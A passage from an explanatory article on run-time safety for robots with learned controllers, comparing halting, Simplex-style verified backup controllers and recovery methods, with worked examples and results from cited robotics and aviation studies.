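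### The conditions for relying on a halt

ISO 10218 also has a narrow scope. Part 1 assumes a workplace that excludes the public and where the operators are working adults, and it leaves out the hazards of mounting an arm on a moving platform. Part 2, in the preview from ISO (2025), also allows for workplaces that merely restrict public access. These limits remove many of the situations in which stopping would be dangerous. What remains can be written as four conditions:

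1. The stop works without the learned policy, and the machine comes to rest before it can reach anyone.
2. The machine and its load stay where they are once stopped, even if the power fails.
3. Nobody depends on the machine continuing to move.
4. Waiting costs only production, and someone will come to deal with the cause.

A fixed arm in a fenced cell can meet all four conditions. The fence largely satisfies the first. Under the Machinery Regulation, opening an interlocked gate must trigger a stop, and if a person could reach the danger zone before the motion ends, the gate must stay locked until the risk has passed. The arm meets the second condition because it is bolted down and has brakes, provided the gripper also keeps its hold. Nobody is inside the fence to need the arm, and unfinished parts can wait on the conveyor.

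The conditions start to fail outside the cell, most obviously for walking robots and cars in traffic. Even a fenced arm can fail the fourth condition if it stops while holding a part inside a furnace.

### A learned robot with shutdown as the last resort

Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, use halting as a fail-safe for a learned policy on a heavy wheeled robot at Tampere University. The paper gives the robot's mass as 4,836 kg in one place and 6,000 kg in others. Electric motors drive hydraulic pumps, which turn the wheels, and the robot steers by running the wheels on its left and right sides at different speeds.

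A small neural network on each side converts the desired wheel speed into a motor speed. The experimenters trained the networks on a million pairs of motor speeds and measured wheel speeds. In operation, each network receives only the desired speed, not the actual wheel speed, so it cannot correct an error, however well it has learned how the machine behaves.

A monitor makes up for this by computing the speed error *e*, the measured wheel speed minus the desired one, and comparing its size with two limits. In the main test these were, in metres per second,

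*ζ*(*t*) = 0.02*e*^(−0.35*t*) + 0.02 and *o*(*t*) = 0.06*e*^(−0.03*t*) + 0.04,

where *t* is the time in seconds and the *e* before each exponent is the usual mathematical constant. (The paper's text and chart differ slightly on the second limit, and these are the chart's values.) Both limits start wide, to allow for a rough start, and then tighten.

The network controls the system while the error stays below *ζ*. The first time the error reaches *ζ*, control passes to a robust adaptive controller, which does use the measured speed and corrects harder as the error approaches the outer limit, *o*. If the error reaches *o*, the system shuts down. The handover is latched, so the network does not regain control for the rest of the session, even if the error disappears a moment later. Without the latch, the backup could reduce the error, return control to the network, and have to take over again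 almost immediately.

Heydari Shahna and Mattila ran three tests:

| | Controller | Path | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Networks alone | Circle, 6 m radius, 200 s | None | Error stayed within the inner limit |
| 2 | Adaptive controller alone | Same circle | Motor command raised by 8% at 130 s | Error stayed within the outer limit, but was larger than in the first test |
| 3 | Both, with the latch | S-shaped, 180 s | Motor command raised by 15% at 82 s | Control passed to the adaptive controller, which recovered by about 84 s |

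The handover in the third test was fast. The paper gives the time as 80.001 s, which is before the disturbance. This is presumably an error for 82.001 s, one control step after the disturbance.

None of the tests triggered the shutdown, and the third could hardly have done so. The left wheels were turning at roughly 0.15 m/s, and if wheel speed is proportional to motor speed, a 15% increase adds about 0.023 m/s. That is just over the inner limit of 0.02 m/s, but the left side would have stayed within the outer limit, about 0.045 m/s at that moment, even if nothing had corrected the error. The experiment is decent evidence that the handover works on this machine, though it comes from one run with an artificial disturbance, and it provides no evidence about the halt.

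The shutdown also has a weakness that the relay circuit avoids. The published code stops the robot if *o*² − *e*² is less than or equal to zero and otherwise lets it continue, so a NaN from a speed sensor would pass the check. Letting the robot continue only if the difference is greater than zero would fix this with no drawback. On shutdown, the algorithm stops generating motor commands but does not apply a brake, so it depends on the drives whether the robot, which weighs several tonnes, comes to rest and stays there on a slope.

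The middle controller reduces the number of stops. An earlier version in the same paper had only the network and a shutdown at the inner limit, and would have ended the third test at 82 seconds. Heydari Shahna and Mattila criticise that version as conservative because it stops the machine at the boundary without trying to steer it back.

### Objections from the factory floor

The most obvious objection to cutting power is that the robot may drop its load. Brakes that clamp when they lose power hold the joints in place, but they do not keep the gripper closed. A gripper that a spring holds shut will keep its load, whereas one that relies on suction may let go when the pump stops. The Machinery Regulation requires that loads on lifting machinery not fall freely or creep dangerously, even if the power fails completely. Designers can meet that requirement with ordinary components, which is a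 fair answer to the objection, although someone has to check the gripper as carefully as the arm.

Brakes that hold the arm firmly create a different danger if a person is caught under it. The emergency stop does not free the person and may lock the arm against them. This breaks the third condition, because the person now needs the machine to move. Arms therefore have brakes that can be released by hand. On the ABB arm, only the brake-release circuits keep power after an emergency stop. Both parts of the 2025 standard also have clauses on moving the robot without drive power, and the instruction handbook must cover this.

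When a brake is released, the freed joint may sag onto the trapped person, so the rescuer has to know which joint to release and may have to support the arm first. Relying on a rescuer is reasonable in a factory with trained staff, but it is a poor solution for someone working alone or for a robot in a kitchen.

A third problem is that people who are tired of needless stops find ways to bypass the safeguard. The Machinery Regulation requires guards and protective devices that are hard to bypass and that obstruct the view of the work as little as possible. These requirements make bypassing harder but don't prevent needless stops, which learned policies are likely to make more common. Suppose a monitor checks a policy ten times a second and raises a false alarm only once in every 100,000 checks, which would be impressive. An eight-hour shift contains 288,000 checks, so the robot would stop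 needlessly about three times per shift. With 20 robots, that is nearly 60 stops, each of which may need somebody to walk over and press a button. A gentle stop that keeps hold of the load makes each one less disruptive, and a backup controller like the one on the Tampere robot can prevent some of them, but halting alone does not solve the problem.

The remaining danger is in restarting the machine. If the monitor stops an arm because a person has blocked the camera, the image may clear while the person's hand is still next to the gripper. An arm that resumed as soon as the alarm ended would move without warning. The usual protection is to latch the stop and require a manual reset. ABB's emergency stop stays active until someone resets the button, and the motors remain off until that person presses a second button. Part 1 of the 2025 standard has a clause on restart interlocks and resets,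 and both parts include guidance on building them.

RobCo offers a safeguard stop with an optional automatic reset, and Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* describes a setting that lets a user resume work after a protective stop by nudging the arm. An automatic reset can be reasonable if the sensor covers everywhere a person could be standing. It is harder to justify when the stop came from doubt about a learned policy, because a clear image shows only that the camera is working. Someone still has to decide whether the policy is fit to continue, and requiring an operator to press a reset button does not guarantee that they have considered this, especially if they press it sixty times a day.

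## The case for a backup controller

Halting suits a machine that stays put once it has stopped, but a hovering drone or a walking robot needs constant correction to stay up. Other machines are stable enough to halt, but people depend on them to keep working. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, for example, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) tested a learned controller for an artificial pancreas. A patient still needs the right dose of insulin after that controller has gone wrong. Engineers who favour a backup controller argue that something must keep controlling the machine in such cases.

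The backup has an easier job than the policy because it only has to keep the machine safe and can leave the task unfinished. Engineers can therefore sometimes verify the backup when they cannot verify the policy's network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of run-time protection because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. A proof that the backup is safe does not depend on the network's internals, so it remains valid when the network is retrained.

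### How the Simplex architecture works

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. At every control step it does the following:

1. The learned controller reads the machine's state and proposes a command.
2. The verified backup computes its own command from the same state, so that one is always ready.
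3. The monitor works out where the proposed command would take the machine.
4. If the backup could still rescue the machine from there, with some margin, the switch sends the proposed command to the motors unchanged. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.
5. Once the backup is in control, a return rule decides when the learned controller may have the machine back, if ever.

Designs differ most in their rules for returning control from the backup to the learned policy. Phan and colleagues say that in the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently. Their own design returns control to the network and also retrains it to make it safer. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows a return once the machine is safe and stable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial from a team led by the US Air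 Force, connects the choice to the backup's purpose. Some backups only get the machine out of danger before returning control, while others finish the remaining work themselves, though less well than the policy would have.

The hard part is finding the recoverable set, the states from which the backup can keep the machine safe. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that keeps falling while the backup is in control. The most common form is *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *x* lists the state variables, such as position and speed, and *P* is a matrix that makes *V* positive everywhere except at the target state. If *V* always falls under the backup, a machine that starts with *V* below 1 stays below 1. The states with *V* < 1 form an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions. If that shape lies inside the safe set, every state in it is recoverable.

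Hobbs and colleagues give an example with two state variables, the position *x*₁ and velocity *x*₂ of a mass, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The backup makes the mass behave as if it were on a damped spring, with acceleration −*x*₁ − *x*₂. They use

*V* = 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂².

The time derivative of *V* is −0.2*x*₁² − 2*x*₂², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The ellipse *V* < 1 fits inside the permitted square and covers about 69% of it. The remaining 31% includes some recoverable states and some unrecoverable ones, such as a mass at position 1 that is still moving outwards. A Lyapunov function proves that the states inside its boundary are recoverable, but does not determine whether the others are.

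### A pole that falls over slowly

The effect of delay is easier to see with a single state variable. Take a pole that a motor balances upright, and let *x* be its lean in degrees. In a much simplified model, the lean at the next control step is

*x*(next) = 1.1*x* + *u*,

where *u* is the motor's correction. Without a correction, the lean grows by 10% a step. Suppose that the pole is safe while |*x*| is at most 8.

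Freezing fails here because, with a zero command, a lean of 1° grows by 10% a step. It reaches 7.4° after 21 steps and leaves the safe set at 8.1° after 22. Repeating the last command is hardly better. A correction of −0.1 holds the pole at exactly 1°, but if the true lean is 1.01°, the extra hundredth of a degree also grows by 10% a step, and the pole leaves the safe set after 69 steps.

A backup whose correction is at most 0.5 in either direction can bring the pole back only if that correction exceeds the growth, which requires 0.1|*x*| < 0.5, or |*x*| < 5. At exactly 5° it can only hold the pole still. From 5.1° the pole falls even at the backup's maximum correction, but the lean does not pass 8° until the 36th step. For the first 35 steps, the pole is still in the safe set even though the backup cannot save it. A backup that could correct by up to 0.8 could hold the pole at 8°, and the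 recoverable set would then equal the safe set.

The monitor has to act before the lean reaches 5°, because the policy keeps control until the switch takes effect. If the policy can push the pole outwards by up to 0.3° per step, a lean of *x* can grow to 1.1*x* + 0.3 during one step of delay. This must stay below 5, so the trigger must be below about 4.27°. With two steps of delay, the worst case is 1.21*x* + 0.63, and the trigger must be below 3.61°. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a rougher rule, which shrinks the recoverable set by the farthest the state can move in one step. Here that distance is 0.8°, so the trigger is 4.2°.

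The highest safe trigger also depends on how hard the policy can push:

| Delay before the switch | Policy can push by 0.3 | Policy can push by 0.5 | Policy can push by 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4.27° | 4.09° | 3.64° |
| 2 steps | 3.61° | 3.26° | 2.40° |
| 5 steps | 1.97° | 1.21° | None |
| 10 steps | 0.08° | None | None |

"None" means that it was not safe to let the policy control even an upright pole. This supports Al-Eryani's requirement that the backup have more authority than the policy it replaces.

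The rule has some slack in this model, since a backup half as strong as the policy can still handle a delay of a step or two. The slack disappears if the push continues after the switch, perhaps because the policy has picked up something heavy. A steady outward push of 0.3 cancels all but 0.2 of the backup's strength and shrinks the recoverable set to 2°, and a steady push of 0.5 cancels all of it.

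### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built such systems around two real machines. The first was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm and a pole turns freely at the arm's end. A small neural network was trained in simulation to keep the pole upright. The backup was a linear controller, whose recoverable set was approximated by an ellipsoid *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, where *x* contains the two angles and their speeds.

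The backup took over when *x*ᵀ*Px* reached 1 and handed control back when it fell below 0.1. The expression is quadratic, so at 0.1 the state is about a third of the way from the centre to the edge.

Both controllers ran on one chip, separated by a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The network ran under Linux on three processor cores. The backup and the monitor ran under a real-time operating system on a fourth core, together with the code that read the sensors and drove the motor. The network could affect the motor only by leaving commands for the software on the fourth core to read. The monitor also checked that these commands were recent, so the network would also lose control of the pendulum if it crashed or ran late.

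The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the motor command changed every 4. In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the network and getting an answer back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest answer arrived with about 0.02 milliseconds to spare. Computing *x*ᵀ*Px* took less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched control to the backup, which brought the pole back to near upright, and the network then resumed control. The paper illustrates this with one recorded push, which is good evidence that the mechanism works but little help in estimating how often it would fail.

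The monitor also left out the prediction in step 3 of the Simplex sequence. It tested the current state, not the state that the next command would produce, so a bad enough command could in principle have put the pendulum in an unrecoverable state before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They skipped the prediction because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they report that the problem never occurred. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, with the model's parameters varied by 5%, and found no unrecoverable states. The omission was probably harmless on this pendulum, but a designer with a less cautious ellipsoid could not assume the same.

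The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20 m course through laboratory corridors. Its network received three lidar distances (ahead and 45 degrees to either side) and chose the speed and turning rate. The monitor used three zones, based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, instead of a Lyapunov function. The first two capped the speed at 1.5 m/s and 1 m/s. The third stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop.

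| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| Constant command close to the top speed of 3 m/s, towards a wall or obstacle | The zones slowed the rover and it stopped without a collision |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the moving rover | The monitor ordered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds |
| Network's output doubled, to imitate an attack | The rover weaved, the zones capped its speed, and it finished the course without a stop |

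A rover moving at 1 m/s covers 10 cm in one lidar period, so the delay was acceptable at this speed. However, the last resort in these tests was a halt, which suits a rover because it can wait in a corridor for someone to come. The tests therefore support the previous section's case for halting as much as the case for a backup controller. The pendulum is a better test of a backup that must keep working, but as Nesti and colleagues point out, it hardly needed a network. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance, the general name for such designs, wherever a simple controller could do the whole job, because every added component costs money and can itself fail.

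### Aircraft that cannot stop

An aeroplane's backup controller has to bring it to a condition it can maintain in flight. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of circling in a safe area for aeroplanes and a safe orbit for spacecraft.

The best-known backup in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It protects against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fabara (2012), writing for the Air Force's test wing, counts 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

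The system's only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear. This is a Simplex design in which a prediction replaces the precomputed ellipsoid and the pilot replaces the learned policy.

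Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was still shouting over the radio when the system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. It also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. It is usually hard to know whether a pilot would have pulled up unaided, but much easier when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science reports two more such cases over Nevada, in which the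 system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground and the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. A pull-up based on a faulty navigation unit could fly an inverted aircraft into the ground, so the system must not act when a component it depends on has failed. Pilots also have to be able to fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and began to recover when they felt they had to. From these choices, the engineers decided to count an intervention as a nuisance if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At 400 knots, an aircraft covers about 300 m in that time.

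Auto GCAS is strong evidence that a backup can take over from a failed controller and save lives, but this evidence applies only partly to learned policies. Auto GCAS monitors a trained pilot, who rarely needs rescuing, and the hazard is ground that has already been mapped. A learned policy might need rescuing far more often, and from obstacles that are not on any map.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out the same architecture as a list of requirements for unmanned aircraft. The unverified part, which the standard calls the complex function, may be a neural network. The designer must surround it with an input manager, a monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function (the standard's term for the backup), all built to the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires. The input manager must screen the data for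 faults, including not-a-number values, before anything else uses it.

The standard also defines where such a system counts as protected. If *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on are the conditions in which each backup has been shown to work, and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are those in which each monitor can detect trouble, the system's coverage is

(*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂ ∪ …) ∩ (*M*₁ ∪ *M*₂ ∪ …).

If a drone's backup can land it in winds of up to 10 m/s and its monitor works only in daylight, the system has coverage only in daylight and in winds of up to 10 m/s. The designer must keep the system within its coverage and account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, as in the pole example. A manufacturer can then update the network after certification with less new paperwork. However, ASTM warns that run-time assurance should not make up for a badly designed complex function.

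### Why copies of the network do not help

An older way to protect a function that must not stop is to install several copies of it. Suppose three computers vote on each command, and each fails on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two fail on the same flight, which happens about three times in a million flights. Now suppose 5% of each computer's failures have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a shared power supply. Those failures alone make the vote fail on 50 flights in a million. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and even when it is a small share of all failures, it can account for most failed votes.

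A degenerate region is a common cause of failure for identical copies of one network. The copies have the same weights and receive the same image, so they all produce the same wrong command and the vote is unanimous. Replication still protects against a burnt-out processor, but not against a scene missing from the training data. The spare guidance unit on the first Ariane 5 didn't help because it ran the same software as the main unit and failed in the same way.

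Training three networks separately on the same data is a partial improvement at best. They may disagree in unfamiliar situations, which a monitor could use as a warning, but all three are affected by the same gaps in the data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) instead recommends diverse design, in which the channels use different algorithms or sensor types and so have fewer failures in common. A Simplex backup is already diverse, since an engineer derives it from equations of motion while the network learns from examples.

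The two controllers need to differ in everything they use. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the network, the monitor and the backup all relied on the same lidar, and the rover used its camera only to find a marker at the end of the course. A lidar that overestimated the distance to a wall would have given all three the same wrong reading. The paper recommends a separate check for sensor faults but does not include one. The two controllers also shared a chip, so the hypervisor protected the backup from faulty software but not from a chip failure.

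A less visible common cause of failure is the model of the machine, which the monitor uses to decide which states are recoverable and engineers use to design the backup. If the robot carries twice the weight the model assumes, the backup will be too weak and the monitor will switch to it too late.

### A cautious monitor wastes much of the machine

Critics of backup controllers object that a small recoverable set keeps the machine out of many states that are safe. With two steps of delay, the policy in the pole example may use only 3.61° of the 8° that are safe, or 45%. The loss is worse on real machines, which have more state variables. If the usable range of each of six independent variables shrank to 45%, the policy would have less than 1% of the safe volume left.

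The objection is serious, and designers face pressure to cut margins. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's side zones smaller than its front zone because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. They judged this acceptable because the network could not normally drive the rover faster than 1 m/s.

There are two main ways to recover some of the lost space. One is to simulate the backup from the machine's current state, as Auto GCAS does, so that the system needs no single region that is valid everywhere. This takes more computing at run time, and predictions become less reliable further into the future. The other is to provide several backups that work in different places. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two for a vehicle that must stay within 1 m of its path. Designers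 analyse each backup beforehand, and the software builds the recoverable region for the present situation as the vehicle drives. This took 0.03 milliseconds on average in a control period of 50 milliseconds. The slowest case took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times the average, which the paper says needs further investigation. A safety monitor has to be designed around the slowest case, but here that used only about 8% of the period.

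### Switching back and forth

A Simplex system can also chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth between its two controllers. Suppose a cautious designer sets the pole's trigger at 2° and returns control to the policy as soon as the lean falls below 2°. A faulty policy that always pushes outwards by 0.3 increases the lean from 1.9° to 2.39°. The backup reduces it to 2.13° and then to 1.84°, and the policy pushes it back out to 2.33°. This cycle continues indefinitely, with the policy in control on one step in every two or three. Hobbs and colleagues warn that chattering can wear out the actuators and give passengers a rough ride. Alternating between two controllers can even make a machine unstable.

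The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets the threshold for returning control well inside the threshold for taking it away. If the policy regains control of the pole only below 0.6°, control switches every four to six steps. The pendulum's thresholds of 1 and 0.1 serve the same purpose. Hysteresis slows the cycle but doesn't end it, because the policy in this example is still faulty each time it regains control. A latch ends the cycle but gives up the policy's better performance. ASTM leaves the choice to the designer. It recommends preventing frequent switching, but it requires that the switch itself cause no harmful jolt.

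Some designs, called filters, avoid the hard switch by changing the policy's command as little as safety allows. At a lean of 4.5°, an outward push of 0.3 would take the pole to 5.25°, past the 5° limit for recovery. A Simplex switch would respond with the backup's full correction of −0.5, while a filter would reduce the push to 0.05, the largest that keeps the lean within the limit. The filter's response is smoother, but it can leave the pole at the edge of the recoverable set, where even a slight error in the model can put it beyond recovery. Practical filters therefore also limit how fast the machine may approach the edge.

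### Tasks with no verified backup

The hardest objection to answer is that many tasks have no verified backup. Researchers can prove properties of a linear controller and a pendulum, but nobody has a comparable proof for a humanoid carrying a box down a cluttered staircase. The argument that a backup has the easier job is weak here, because staying upright is most of the problem, and a controller that could manage it would be nearly good enough to do the task.

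*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the backup can be another neural network, with no proof of its own, if the system checks each of its plans before relying on it. At every step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands meant to bring the machine to a state where it can safely remain, and the monitor simulates the result. If the plan passes, the system stores it and the policy continues. If the plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. In simulated case studies, groups of F-16s controlled this way provably avoided collisions, even though their neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands. The section *Can the machine reach a safe stop?* covers learned controllers that bring a robot to rest.

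This means that designers must justify the model the monitor uses for its simulations, rather than the backup itself. Aircraft in open air follow well-understood equations, and each has a safe state to end in. A robot hand pulling a cable out of a tangled drawer has neither advantage. Small differences in friction determine what moves, and a plan that passed the check a second ago may no longer be safe because the drawer's contents have shifted.

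## The case for recovering and carrying on

When a robot hand gets stuck in a tangled drawer, no verified backup can take over, and halting leaves it stuck until somebody comes. Engineers who favour recovery suggest the simpler step of backing off a little and letting the same policy try again. They argue that many degenerate regions are shallow, so a small change to the robot's posture, view or instructions can return the policy to a situation it handles well. In the STEP experiments, a little added noise was enough to move the arm that friction had held still.

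They also argue that halting becomes expensive when false alarms are frequent, because a halted robot needs a person, whereas a retry takes seconds. This argument would be weaker if a stuck policy usually resumed by itself after a short wait, but in the experiments so far it seldom does.

### How much waiting achieves

*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied two policies in simulated kitchens, a VLA and a world action model, which predicts future camera frames along with its actions. Both were fairly reliable at single skills, with success rates of 86.2% and 79.2%, but they often stopped making progress partway through tasks that chain several skills together. As in the inertia problem, they stopped even though they were able to do the next step.

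The experimenters counted a run as stalled when no subgoal had changed for 320 control steps. They took 500 stalled states from failed runs, restored the simulator to each one and let the policy continue several times. In 97% of these continuations, the policy made no progress in the next 320 steps. They then replaced the task instruction with one for the next subgoal only. For example, if the task was to put a croissant in a pan and turn on the stove, and the croissant was already in the pan, the new instruction was just to turn on the burner. This made the share of continuations that completed the next subgoal 4.6 times as high.

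That increase of 10.5 percentage points took the share from about 3% to about 13%. One sentence with the right instruction was therefore enough to end some stalls, but most continuations still failed to complete the next subgoal in the time allowed. The 97% figure probably also slightly overstates how often waiting fails, because the states came only from failed runs. The sample leaves out stalls that a policy escaped unaided before going on to succeed.

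The content of the instruction mattered more than its wording. Paraphrasing the original task had no clear effect, but naming the wrong step reduced task success below its level with the original instruction. Using an off-the-shelf vision-language model to choose the next step from a list, based only on the camera images, achieved 91% of the gain.

In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) tested waiting more directly, on two real robot arms. They provoked alarms by covering the camera or the target, among other things. Their detector compares each camera image with images from normal runs and raises an alarm if even the closest match is too different. The robot then tries up to three responses, starting with the least disruptive. It first pauses for four or five seconds. If the alarm persists, it shifts the arm by about 2 cm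 in case a slightly different view helps. If that fails too, it moves to a starting position similar to ones from which the policy has succeeded before and begins again.

| | Reaching for a door handle | Placing an object in a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Success under disturbance, policy alone | 0% | 48% |
| Success under disturbance, with recovery | 75% | 60% |
| Trials for each figure | 20 | 25 |
| Pauses that worked | 3 of 48 | 3 of 37 |
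| Small shifts that worked | 3 of 45 | 2 of 31 |
| Restarts that worked | 9 of 42 | 7 of 29 |

The pause alone worked about 6% of the time in the first task and 8% in the second. The test put pausing at a slight disadvantage. In the bowl task, the experimenters removed each disturbance after five to eight seconds, so a pause of four or five seconds would often have ended too soon. Many of the alarms were also false, so the robot had nothing to wait for.

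Restarting worked best in both tasks. The difference was large in the door-handle task, with 15 successes compared with none. In the bowl task it was three trials in 25, which could easily be chance. The bowl result was also limited by the policy, which succeeded only 56% of the time without any disturbance.

### Retracing the arm's motion

Returning to the start throws away whatever the robot has already achieved. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, describe a method called Backtrack that goes back only part of the way. It leaves the VLA itself unchanged and works as follows:

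1. A small network, the failure-prediction head, estimates the probability that the current episode will end in failure. It runs once for each batch of actions.
2. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the controller pauses the policy.
3. The arm retraces its recent motion, either for a fixed number of steps or until the estimate drops below a second, much lower threshold.
4. The policy takes over again with the same instruction. During a cooldown, 50 steps in the main tests, the head cannot trigger another retreat, so the arm has time to leave the state it has just returned to.
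5. After three retreats the controller switches the trigger off, and the policy runs unassisted until time runs out.

The head needs little extra computation because its inputs are internal signals that the VLA already computes, and it adds less than 1% to the number of parameters. Landeg and Tambe trained it on thousands of the policy's own runs and labelled every frame with the outcome of its run, so nobody had to demonstrate a recovery or mark when a run went wrong.

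The controller reverses the motion the arm achieved, which can differ from the motion the policy commanded. Suppose the policy orders the hand 5 cm forward and a box stops it after 2 cm. Reversing the achieved motion returns the hand to where it started, while reversing the command would pull it 3 cm past that point. The controller also replays the gripper's commands, so the gripper reopens when the arm retreats past the point where it grasped something.

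Landeg and Tambe tested Backtrack with three VLAs on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of four suites with ten tasks each. The policies failed most often on LIBERO-Long, whose tasks have several steps.

| Policy | LIBERO-Long, policy alone | LIBERO-Long, with Backtrack | Fall in failures on LIBERO-Long | Change in success over all four suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% | +3.4 points |
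| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% | +0.8 points |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% | +1.7 points |

Extra time does not explain these gains, because both arms of the comparison had twice the benchmark's usual time limit and the retreats used up part of it. On its own, doubling the limit raised success by only 2.3 to 3.7 points, which is more evidence that a failing policy seldom recovers if left alone. The gain for π0.5 is the least certain, because it was 0.7 points instead of 1.6 on the random seeds not used to choose the settings.

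The same policy may succeed the second time because the arm returns only approximately to where it was, because objects have moved, or because the policy samples different actions. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

Backtrack returns the arm to an earlier position but does not restore the scene. A cup that the arm has knocked over stays knocked over, and the arm can touch things again while it reverses. A test on MetaWorld, a second simulated benchmark, gives some idea of how much reversing physically reduces the benefit. It compared a physical retreat with one in which the simulator placed the arm in its earlier position, taking no time and touching nothing on the way. The instant version raised success by 5.7 points and the physical one by 2.8.

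All of the Backtrack results come from simulation. Some evidence from a real arm supports a related method, in which a monitor detects trouble and the system adds a recovery instruction to the original one. In *VLA-Corrector*, Song, Qian and colleagues (2027) moved the target object after the robot had started, in three tasks of 40 trials each. Average success was 88.3% with the added instruction and 82.5% without it, a difference of seven trials in 120.

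### Rescued failures and spoiled successes

An intervention that rescues some runs can spoil others that were going well. Let *S* be the share of episodes in which the policy succeeds by itself and *F* = 1 − *S* the share in which it fails. Suppose the intervention rescues a fraction *c* of the failures and disrupts a fraction *b* of the successes. The rescues add *cF* to the success rate and the disruptions subtract *bS*, so

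change in success = *cF* − *bS*.

If a policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 episodes, an intervention that rescues 40% of the failures gains 40 successes. If it also disrupts 5% of the original successes, it loses 45, and the robot would have done better without it. The intervention helps only when *b*/*c* is less than *F*/*S*, where *b* is the fraction of successes it disrupts, *c* is the fraction of failures it rescues, and *F* and *S* are the numbers of failures and successes without it.

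Good policies are therefore hard to improve by adding recovery. On one of the easier LIBERO suites, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time, so *S* is 124 times *F*. As Landeg and Tambe note, disrupting 1% of those successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. The falls of 19% to 48% are net figures, equal to *c* − *bS*/*F* by the same identity, so Backtrack may have rescued a larger share of failures.

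Whether an alarm improves success depends partly on the response to it. On LIBERO-Long, lowering the trigger threshold for π0.5 from 0.99 to 0.90 makes the head catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. At 0.90, a fixed retreat of 50 steps still improved success by 0.8 points, while a retreat of up to 150 steps reduced it by 1.9 points. Landeg and Tambe suggest that the longer retreats used up too much of the episode, though they did not isolate the cause.

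CoachSI contains a more striking case. Tao and colleagues also left the language model in place permanently, so that it chose an instruction for every batch of actions, about 43 times per episode. It rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy failed alone. Yet overall success fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. With *S* = 0.474, *F* = 0.526 and *c* = 0.287, the identity gives

−0.055 = 0.287 × 0.526 − 0.474*b*,

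so *b* is about 0.43. Out of 1,080 episodes, the coach gained about 163 and lost about 222. To break even, it could have disrupted no more than about 32% of the successes.

This calculation is valid only if both figures describe the same runs. That is very likely, because Tao and colleagues give both for the evaluation episodes with the coach in the loop and pair their comparisons by episode. However, they do not say so explicitly, and they do not report the 43% themselves.

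The loss was plausibly this large because the coach changed the policy's instructions whether or not the policy had stalled, and a wrong instruction is worse than none. A coach that stepped in only after a stall would probably spoil far fewer runs. Tao and colleagues instead used the coach only to produce training data. They discarded the coached runs that failed, which removes most of the damage that a bad instruction can do, then relabelled the successful runs with the original task instruction and fine-tuned the policy on them. Without a coach, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 56.8% of episodes, or 59.3% when the coach that produced the data had received a description of the simulator's state instead of images.

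### Deciding whether to step in

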